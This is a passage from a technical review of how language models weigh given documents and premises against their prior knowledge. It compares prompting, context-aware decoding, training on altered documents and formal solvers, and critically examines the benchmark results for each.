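None of these experiments includes a leading proprietary model, and the largest model in any of them has 32 billion parameters. Only the developers of models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can record or change those models' hidden states. It is unknown whether validity and plausibility align as closely in those models, or whether single heads have as much influence.

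Steering may matter least for belief bias, the best-studied problem, because several strong models from 2025 already showed almost none on short syllogisms. Altered puzzles and unstated requirements still cause errors in newer models, but these studies did not test steering on either. It would also be harder to specify what the vector should represent in these cases, because the fact that matters differs from one riddle or errand to the next, whereas validity is the same property in every syllogism.

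The experiments on validity and plausibility measured hidden states at a single point, just before the answer, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before answering. By then, its reasoning may already have determined the answer, and changing the hidden states at that point could make the answer contradict the reasoning.

For knowledge conflicts, Augenstein reports that her group compared many ways to make models use a document, from simple prompts to interventions inside the model. They tested these methods on documents from real searches as well as artificial conflicts. No method was clearly best overall. Larger models used documents better on average, but a smaller model could outperform them with the method that suited it best.

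## Instructions, hints and longer reasoning

Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, which most users don't have. But anyone can change the prompt, and users of many models can also choose how much the model reasons before it answers.

### Prompts that point to the given facts

Researchers have tried prompts that:

- warn the model that the problem is correct as written and that it should follow the literal wording
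- have it restate the situation before it answers
- ask it to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed
- ask it to break the goal down into steps or resources
- attribute a document's claims to a speaker and ask for that speaker's opinion

The last idea comes from *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023). If a document states that London is the capital of Poland, the prompt attributes this statement to a narrator and asks what the capital of Poland is in the narrator's opinion. Remembering Warsaw does not answer that question, so the model has to use the statement. Of the methods the paper compared, this one and worked examples with counterfactual content were the most effective.

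Attributing a claim to a narrator tells the model to accept the claim for the sake of the question instead of weighing it as evidence. That suits a user who wants to know what a document claims, but not one who wants to know whether the claim is true. Recent models may not need this technique, since all five that Jeripity Venkata tested followed a false document every time they were told to answer only from it.

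A warning helps less with altered puzzles. The table gives the accuracy Yan and colleagues measured for each model on their text puzzles when the prompt included the warning alone, the warning and the original puzzle with its solution, or five other altered puzzles with their solutions.

| Model | Altered, no help (%) | Altered, warning (%) | Altered, warning and solved original (%) | Altered, five solved examples (%) | Original, without / with warning (%) |
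|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 86.1 / 86.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8 | 35.4 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 77.3 / 72.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 80.9 / 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.0 | 27.8 | 86.5 / 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 20.9 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 33.0 | 81.9 / 44.4 |

The warning also lowered accuracy on the original puzzles by about 3 points on average. Gemini 2.0 Pro gained 11 points on the altered puzzles but lost 37 on the originals. Yan and colleagues found that, with the warning, models often interpreted wording too strictly. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness instead of giving a definite answer.

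The largest gains were on puzzles with no solution. When the prompt included the warning and one example of another unsolvable puzzle, GPT-4.5's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3.1% to 11.3%. These scores cover only unsolvable puzzles, so they would also rise if the example made a model more likely to call any puzzle unsolvable.

### One prompt and one car wash

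The most impressive gain from a prompt was on the car-wash question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo instructed the model to describe the situation, the task, the action that achieves the task, and the result, following the STAR method that job applicants learn for interviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 trials without the STAR prompt and in 17 of 20 (85%) with it.

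Giving the model more facts helped less than giving it the STAR steps. When the prompt stated that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, but left out the STAR steps, the model was right in 6 of 20 trials. Jo attributes the difference to the task step. In the trials with STAR, the model described the task mainly in terms of the car in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in all three wrong ones. This fits Jo's explanation, but a model that was already likely to recommend driving might also describe the task in terms of the car.

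The steps also seemed to make mistakes harder to correct. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected 95% to 100% of its mistakes in the conditions without STAR, but only two of three with STAR.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the STAR prompt alone, the model chose driving in all 20 trials of one run and all 100 of a second. Jo also placed the same four steps inside a longer prompt, the one of more than 60 lines used by InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. With that prompt, the model was right in none of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

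Jo argues that the longer prompt, especially its instruction to "lead with specifics", made the model state its conclusion before reasoning. In one separate test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and then noticed that the car had to be there.

The main results fit this explanation poorly. If the model had only reasoned too late, its answers should still have mentioned the requirement somewhere. Jo's automatic check found it mentioned in none of the 20 answers with the first profile and in only 7 of the 20 with the second. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which may have left little room for the four steps. Jo did not test these instructions separately.

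The follow-up has no trials of Sonnet 4.6 without the STAR steps either, so we can't tell how much the steps contributed to its perfect score. Both studies also use only one question, always in a version where driving is the right answer, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have done just as well.

### The same idea on matched pairs

Li and colleagues tested prompts on CORE-100, whose matched pairs show whether a prompt only makes a model more cautious. They put one of three instructions before each question: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal down into steps or resources. The table shows how much each instruction changed selectivity.

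| Model | Think step by step | List preconditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

The researchers preregistered these twelve comparisons, fixing the analysis in advance. Even if no prompt had any effect, twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). After correcting for this, the researchers found one significant change, the gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek-R1 when it was told to break down the goal. The gain came mostly from missing fewer requirements. The same instruction seemed to make GPT-OSS-120B worse, but that result was not significant after the correction.

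The main analysis leaves out a fourth prompt because it hints at the contrast that the pairs measure. The prompt told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was unavailable. With it, the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that over-applied requirements rose by 31 percentage points, and the model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions where the requirement did apply, so a test with only those questions would have missed the over-application.

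The test may understate what prompts can do. It required the chosen option on the first line of the reply, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand would have to answer before listing anything. This objection doesn't apply to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are reasoning models, and their six results split evenly between gains and losses. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are also imprecise. Its confidence interval for listing preconditions runs from −0.04 to +0.10, so a useful gain is possible. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction and did not test the STAR prompt itself.

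Stating the requirement outright worked better for models that tended to miss it. In a scenario about transporting a couch, the researchers added that the couch was far too heavy to carry. For comparison, another version instead included an equally long remark about its fabric cover. Stating the requirement raised accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant remark for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3 32B. For the other models the advantage was at most 7 points. However, users must identify the requirement before they can state it, and that is most of the problem.

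### How a score can rise without better selectivity

On HOB, the broader benchmark without strict pairs, instructing GPT-5.4 to list preconditions seemed to help it considerably. The share of prompts on which all ten of its answers were correct rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points when a requirement applied and increased over-application by 4.9 points, so its selectivity fell slightly.

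This strict score can make a small improvement look large. If a model were equally accurate on every prompt, raising the share of correct individual answers from 95.9% to 97.1% would produce the whole gain. This is only an illustration, since real prompts vary in difficulty. Still, a prompt that makes answers more consistent can raise the score without making the model much better at noticing requirements.

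The total also mixes prompts that have a hidden requirement with prompts that don't. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the basic prompts with a requirement but rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on the versions without it, so its total rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, so mixing them does not explain its gain. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to one cause, because the two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring.

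They suggest that GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on CORE-100, since it was already right most of the time when a requirement applied. This is only partly convincing, because the model still got more than half of its answers wrong when something had to be at the destination. Listing preconditions could have reduced these mistakes but barely did.

Automatic grading can also hide the harm a prompt does. As mentioned earlier, when its grading instructions still described the requirement, GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct replies to versions without the requirement, along with all 24 incorrect replies. A model could become cautious on every question and its score would barely drop, because this grader would mark nearly all its replies to these versions wrong anyway.

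HOB used a different grader, Qwen3 32B, and told it when the researchers had removed the requirement, so its errors were probably less serious. Even so, two human graders agreed with it on only 87% and 75% of replies to versions without the requirement, compared with 89% to 97% on the rest.

### When longer reasoning helps

With longer reasoning, the user does not have to guess what the model will overlook. Tighidet and colleagues tested this approach on MemoReason, their set of real documents and copies with invented details. They compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one with extra training to write a chain of thought. On questions that required reasoning, that version was 15.0 points more accurate for real documents and 12.6 points more accurate for invented ones, so the accuracy gap between the two kinds of document grew by 2.4 points.

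They also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B:

| Effort | Real documents (%) | Invented documents (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Moving from low to medium reasoning effort removed 38% of the errors on real documents but only 18% of those on invented ones. High effort was slightly worse than medium on both. The gap between real and invented documents did not differ significantly across the three effort levels, so more reasoning may not have widened the gap, but it didn't close the gap either.

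*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) seems to point the other way. It tested whether models give up a conclusion when they learn of an exception. Each conversation gives general rules about things with made-up names such as "Kitylu", then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model says whether a particular conclusion follows, and a formal procedure determines the correct answer.

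They measured confirmation bias on turns where the model had just answered "yes":

bias gap = accuracy when the new fact supports the conclusion − accuracy when it defeats the conclusion

When Qwen3 32B's thinking mode was turned on, its gap fell from 0.67 to 0.008 on the part of the test about general rules and exceptions, and from 0.30 to 0.07 on the part about properties that pass from a category to its members.

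The belief here is the model's own earlier answer in the conversation. Sadhu and colleagues chose made-up names so that the model could not rely on facts from training. The result is good evidence that a thinking mode can help a model revise an earlier answer, but it does not show that thinking stops prior knowledge from overriding the given facts. The measure also can't separate confirmation bias from a habit of repeating "yes", since a model that always said "yes" would have a gap of 1.

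Reasoning did not remove this bias in every model. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 0.67 on the first part and almost none on the second. When a new fact in the first part defeated the conclusion, the model correctly identified the fact as weakening the conclusion in 95.4% of cases, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself in only 20.3%.

The kind of task seems to matter more than the length of the reasoning. In the conversations about made-up things, a model can find the answer by going through the stated rules again, and it has no stock solution to return to. The causal judgements described earlier are similar, and a chain of thought made a smaller model more consistent there too. In MemoReason, the gap reflects how much familiar content helps, and when the models make mistakes, they seldom repeat a remembered answer. Longer reasoning therefore has no single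 false belief to correct, and it can also use familiar content.

Longer reasoning can hurt on altered puzzles, perhaps because the stock solution is itself a series of steps that a model can follow at length. Qwen3 32B's thinking mode nearly removed the bias on made-up rules but lowered accuracy by about 30 points on the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues. These comparisons come from separate experiments, so the explanation is still a conjecture. Li and colleagues did not vary the length of reasoning on CORE-100, so it is unclear whether longer reasoning would make models more selective about unstated requirements.

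## Decoding, training and formal solvers

Prompting a model to use the given facts doesn't guarantee that it will. Developers can also change the method for selecting each word of the output, train the model on documents that contradict what it learned earlier, or hand the reasoning to a separate program.

### Running the model with and without the document

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text, usually by picking the most probable next token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which computes the probabilities for each token twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

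p(answer with document)^(1+a) / p(answer without document)^a

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose a model gives the remembered answer a probability of 0.9 and the document's answer 0.1 when it has no document. With the document, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. For a = 1, the calculation is:

- remembered answer: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4
- document's answer: 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

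Dividing each by their sum gives 0.2 and 0.8. The document made the answer it supports four times as probable. This alone did not change the model's preferred answer, but CAD amplifies the increase.

CAD helped most where models made little use of the document. For LLaMA 30B, it raised the share of answers that matched altered passages from 9.6% to 37.7%, and the share of famous proverbs given an unusual ending from 25.8% to 50.6%. The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5 11B, an instruction-tuned model. Its answers already matched 73.0% of the altered passages without CAD and 77.1% with it, while its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

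### Adapting the strength to the conflict

A fixed strength *a* does harm when the model's memory and the document agree. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) instead sets *a* for each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the document. This divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the example above it is about 0.09, so the probability of the document's answer rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, and the remembered answer remains more probable.

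Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, added two signs of confidence: how much the document reduces the model's uncertainty, and how far the top token leads the second when the document is present. They report results for Llama 3 70B on NQ-Swap, which contains altered passages, and TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions with unaltered ones.

| Decoding method | NQ-Swap (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
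|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 |
| CAD | 81.3 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| AdaCAD | 70.1 | 88.8 | 68.7 |
| CoCoA | 88.3 | 93.0 | 77.9 |

CoCoA's gain on NQ-Swap is hard to explain from its published formula, which takes a weighted average of the model's probabilities with and without the document. If the remembered answer is more probable than the document's answer in both cases, it is also more probable in the average.

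Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, represent CoCoA with an extra term that pushes the weight above 1, which would better explain the gain. But when they ran CoCoA, it did worse on average than ordinary decoding in all four models they tested. For Llama 3 8B, CoCoA averaged 23.5% and ordinary decoding 35.4%, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues report 71.7% for CoCoA and 60.4% for ordinary decoding on a partly different set of tests. Ordinary decoding also scored 54.4% on TriviaQA in one paper and 85.7% in the other, so the set-ups must differ considerably. The disagreement about CoCoA remains unresolved.

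### What happens when the document is false

Nothing in CAD's formula depends on whether the document is true. If the remembered answer in the example was right, CAD has replaced it with a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues express this in log-odds. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the document's answer against the remembered one without the document, and L₁ the same quantity with it. CAD and its successors all give

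new log-odds = (1 − τ) × L₀ + τ × L₁

Setting τ to 0 uses memory alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary decoding. CAD sets τ to 1 + a. In the example, L₀ is −2.2 and L₁ is −0.4, so the more probable answer changes when τ rises above about 1.23. If a false document already makes the wrong answer more probable than the right one, L₁ is positive, and any τ above 1 makes the wrong answer even more probable.

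Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can move in either direction. It compares the top token's probability with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, τ rises above 1. Otherwise, τ falls below 1, which shifts the output back towards memory. τ differs from 1 by the same divergence that AdaCAD uses. In the example, adding the document lowers the top probability from 0.9 to 0.6, so τ is about 0.91 and the document's answer gets a probability of 0.36.

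To test this, they asked each model three versions of every question without giving it a document, and kept the facts it always got right or always got wrong. They then gave the model a false document for facts it knew and a true one for facts it didn't, using 400 questions of each kind. The table shows how often the models gave the true answer.

| Model | False document, correct memory: ordinary / CAD / ARR (%) | True document, wrong memory: ordinary / CAD / ARR (%) |
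|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5 / 0.8 / 33.3 | 59.5 / 21.8 / 75.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 / 0.3 / 22.5 | 91.3 / 70.5 / 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 / 0.3 / 15.8 | 89.5 / 25.8 / 85.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.8 / 0.5 / 17.0 | 86.5 / 66.0 / 84.3 |

With ordinary decoding, these models almost always followed a document that contradicted a correct memory, so CAD could do little to make them follow documents more often. AdaCAD did no better than ordinary decoding on the false documents, scoring between 0.8% and 3.3%. ARR did much better, but it still got at least two-thirds of these questions wrong, even though the models could answer all of them without a document. When the document was true, ARR scored 2 to 4 points below ordinary decoding in three of the four models, although according to the abstract its gains come without any loss elsewhere.

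ARR can fail when a well-written false document makes a model very confident, because the method uses confidence as a sign of truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their signal does not account for how reliable the source is.

CAD's losses with true documents are at least partly due to a different cause, which is that amplification also affects whether the model continues or stops. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B answered "Sudan" at a τ of 0.75 but copied a whole sentence from the document at a τ of 2. Qwen2.5 7B instead stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". The scoring required an exact match, so it counted an over-long answer as wrong even if it contained the right name.

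### Choosing one source instead of mixing them

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found that mixing is rarely necessary. Their method, NWCAD, makes a choice for each token:

1. If the probabilities with and without the document are similar and the model is confident without it, use the probabilities without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the model has a clear favourite with the document, use the probabilities with the document.
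3. If neither applies, use a contrastive method such as CoCoA.

The third step supplied only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it hardly changed the results. In one example, a model's prior knowledge included the fact that the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979. The passage it was given mentioned an announcement in 1978. Ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all produced the answer 1978, but NWCAD kept the correct date.

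That success was not typical. In a test of 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% correctly without the passage, 29% with it, and 31% with both the passage and NWCAD. The gain is small because NWCAD's first step returns to memory only when the document has changed the probabilities little, while a misleading document does the most damage when it changes them a lot. The "no-worse" guarantee covers only the tokens for which the method chooses memory.

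The drop from 50% to 29% is also only partly the model's mistake. The prompt told it to answer "using only the references above", so when it followed a misleading passage, it was partly doing as instructed.

All these methods need the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. None of the experiments applied them to a leading model of 2026. The problem they address may also have shrunk. When Jeripity Venkata showed recent models a false sentence on its own, most of them accepted it nearly every time.

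### Training on altered documents

Training can make a preference for the document permanent, so that the model needs to run only once. Longpre and colleagues proposed an early approach, counterfactual data augmentation, to remedy the memorisation they had found. It adds altered documents to the training examples and treats the altered answer as correct.

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) extended it in *DisentQA*. For example, when the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the answer is Ukraine in the original passage and Brazil in the altered one. They also paired questions with empty or unrelated passages and trained the model to reply "unanswerable". They trained T5 11B on different combinations of these examples and tested it on 1,365 questions, each with both a genuine and an altered passage.

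| Training examples | Accuracy on genuine passages (%) | Accuracy on altered passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine passages only | 79.3 | 66.8 |
| With altered passages | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| With empty and unrelated passages | 80.8 | 69.3 |
| With all of these | 78.3 | 85.0 |

The full mixture improved accuracy by 18 points on altered passages but reduced it by one point (about 14 questions) on genuine ones. With the altered passages in its training, the model also recognised 99% of unrelated passages as useless, compared with only 28% without them. However, the test passages had the same kind of alteration as the training passages, one name swapped for another, so the 18-point gain doesn't show that the model would follow a document that contradicts its memory in a subtler way.

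Another version of the model gave two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, so that a user could see any conflict and decide which source to believe. With the full training mixture, the two answers were the same for only 18% of altered passages, compared with 99.7% when altered passages were left out of training. But changing the passage could still change the answer from memory. One question asked for the man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. When the passage named Jonathan Cheban, the answer from memory was Scott Disick. When the researchers replaced Cheban with Jason Momoa, the answer from memory became Kanye West.

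Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, trained T5 and PaLM models to follow a relevant document first, then memory, and an irrelevant document last. The training target depends on the document:

- for a relevant document, the answer it gives, even if the researchers have altered it
- for an irrelevant or missing document, the answer the model gave before this training, even if it was wrong

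The second target matters because ordinary training examples often pair a correct answer with a passage that doesn't contain it. A model can fit such an example only by ignoring the passage, and it may learn to ignore useful passages too. Reusing the model's own earlier answer avoids this problem and gives the model practice in answering from memory.

A document counts as relevant if it implies an answer to the question, even if that answer is false. In one altered passage, Roger Waters and David Gilmour were members of the Rolling Stones, and the trained model answered with that band instead of Pink Floyd.

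### Training on preferences and rewards

Later methods for the same purpose include Context-DPO, which uses preference training, and CANOE, which uses reinforcement learning. In preference training, each example contains a prompt and two answers, such as the document's answer and the remembered one, and labels the better answer. Training raises the log-odds of the better answer over the other, relative to their value before training. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model when its own answer matches the document.

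What a model learns this way depends on which cases the training includes. If the document's answer always earns the reward, the best strategy is to follow every document. If a fifth of the documents are false and only true answers earn the reward, following every document succeeds 80% of the time, and the model can do better only if it can tell which documents are false. It might learn to do so from implausible claims or its own confidence, but it cannot learn to detect a false document that looks exactly like a true one.

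A high score on altered documents therefore can't show whether such training has made a model better at using documents or just more likely to follow any document it is given. The test also needs false documents that the model should reject, and questions without any document to check that the model can still answer from memory.

### One syllogism through a formal solver

A formal solver is a program that applies fixed rules of logic to symbols. It has no prior knowledge, so the believability of a conclusion cannot influence it. But in these systems, a language model must first translate the argument into symbols.

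Take an argument from the data that Akinfaderin and Diallo used for SemEval-2026 Task 11, the contest on judging syllogisms regardless of their content: some fish are penguins, all penguins belong to the class of birds, so some birds are fish. The conclusion is false but it follows. Write F(x) for "x is a fish", P(x) for "x is a penguin" and B(x) for "x is a bird". Their system gives the solver, a program called Z3, the premises and the *denial* of the conclusion:

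1. There is an x for which F(x) and P(x) are both true.
2. For every x, if P(x) is true, then B(x) is true.
3. There is no x for which B(x) and F(x) are both true.

The solver checks whether all three statements can be true together. The first requires at least one thing that is both a fish and a penguin. By the second, that thing is also a bird, but the third rules out anything being both a bird and a fish. The three statements can't all be true, so the conclusion follows from the premises and the argument is valid.

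In practice, the system got this argument wrong. The translating model treated "class of birds" as a separate category, C, so the second statement became "if P(x) is true, then C(x) is true". Under this translation, something can be a fish, a penguin and a member of C without being a bird, so all three statements can be true together. The solver reasoned correctly from this faulty translation and declared the argument invalid.

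Muhamad and colleagues use an even simpler check. Gemini 3 Flash replaces the argument's terms with letters, giving "Some A are B. All B are C. Some C are A." A short program then identifies the pattern and looks it up in a table. There are only 256 possible patterns, of which 24 are valid.

### Results at SemEval-2026

The table compares systems with and without a formal check. The last two rows come from cross-validation on the 960 training arguments and the others come from the official test sets, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

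| System and task | Accuracy without / with formal check (%) | Content effect without / with formal check (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues, English | 98.4 / 100 | 2.1 / 0 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, several languages | 96.9 / 100 | 4.2 / 0 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, English with irrelevant premises | 95.8 / 98.9 | 5.0 / 2.0 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, several languages with irrelevant premises | 87.0 / 90.6 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
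| Akinfaderin and Diallo, solver for close votes | 93.4 / 94.3 | 3.4 / 2.9 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo, solver for every argument | 93.4 / 74.7 | 3.4 / 26.3 |

The perfect English result came from correcting only about three of 191 answers, and the content effect before those corrections, 2.1, was already no larger than chance would produce. At least nine entries reached 100% on this task.

Akinfaderin and Diallo use the solver more cautiously. Five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument, and the solver decides only when the vote is three to two, which happened in 76 of 960 cases. It overruled the majority in 30 of these and was right in 19. The researchers suggest that close votes occur where believability has misled some of the models, and that the solver corrects this bias.

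Their figures don't support that explanation well. With about 48 arguments in each group per round of testing, chance alone would produce a content effect of around 4, so neither 3.4 nor 2.9 is evidence of bias. The averages for the four groups show that the solver mainly corrected a tendency to accept invalid arguments. It reduced the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments from 4.9 points to 0.7, but the gap between believable and unbelievable ones grew slightly, from 0.9 to 1.4.

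### How prior knowledge can return in translation

A model's beliefs can still affect how it translates an argument for a formal solver. In one argument, the model translated the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass, as a statement of the form "No humans are made of glass". This reverses the premise's meaning but is true in the real world. Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute the mistake to the double negative, and the example can't show whether belief contributed.

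In all 11 cases where the solver wrongly overruled the vote, it rejected a valid argument, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. If believability made no difference, a split of eight or more out of 11 would still occur about 11% of the time. When the solver was used on every argument, it accepted slightly more of the valid arguments with unbelievable content (53.9%) than of those with believable content (50.5%). Bias in translation is a real possibility, but these results don't establish it, and ordinary misreading causes far more errors.

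Notation affects how much the model misreads. In an early experiment by Muhamad and colleagues, the model reached 99.0% accuracy when problems were translated into sentences like "All A are B" and 96.9% when they were translated into the symbols of first-order logic. A third notation, built from predicates and their arguments, gave 77.5%, below the 92.1% the model achieved without translation.

Prior knowledge can also help a translator. One argument distinguished dogs from canines, but its French version used "chien" for both, so a premise became "every creature that is a chien is a chien". The program then found two categories instead of three and rejected a valid argument. Translating the French into English first fixed such errors. But the French sentence does not contain the distinction, so a model working from it can restore the missing word only by guessing what the writer meant.

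Syllogisms suit this method unusually well because every argument has three categories, and each sentence takes one of four forms. But Akinfaderin and Diallo still had to infer from the labels of seven arguments that the contest used Aristotle's logic.

Most of the questions on which models override the given facts have no such fixed form. A solver could work out that someone should drive to the car wash if it were given the premise that the car has to be there. But the question omits this premise, so the translating model would have to add it. A model that overlooks the requirement when it answers directly could also overlook it when translating.

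### Which source each method trusts

Suppose a document gives ten times the correct dose of a drug, and the model learned the correct dose in training. CAD makes the document's dose more probable, because it is designed for models that give documents too little weight. ARR does the same if the document makes the model more confident, and otherwise shifts probability back towards the learned dose. NWCAD usually follows the document if the document has substantially changed the model's probabilities. A model trained on altered documents repeats the wrong dose because its training rewarded answers that match the document, although the version that gives two answers may also show the learned dose.

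A solver treats the dose as a premise and works out what follows. It would detect an error only if another premise contradicted the dose, and Akinfaderin and Diallo's system does check for contradictory premises before it evaluates an argument. Accepting premises as given is right for stipulations, such as those in a syllogism contest, but when a document is offered as evidence, someone has to decide whether to believe the dose before the solver starts.
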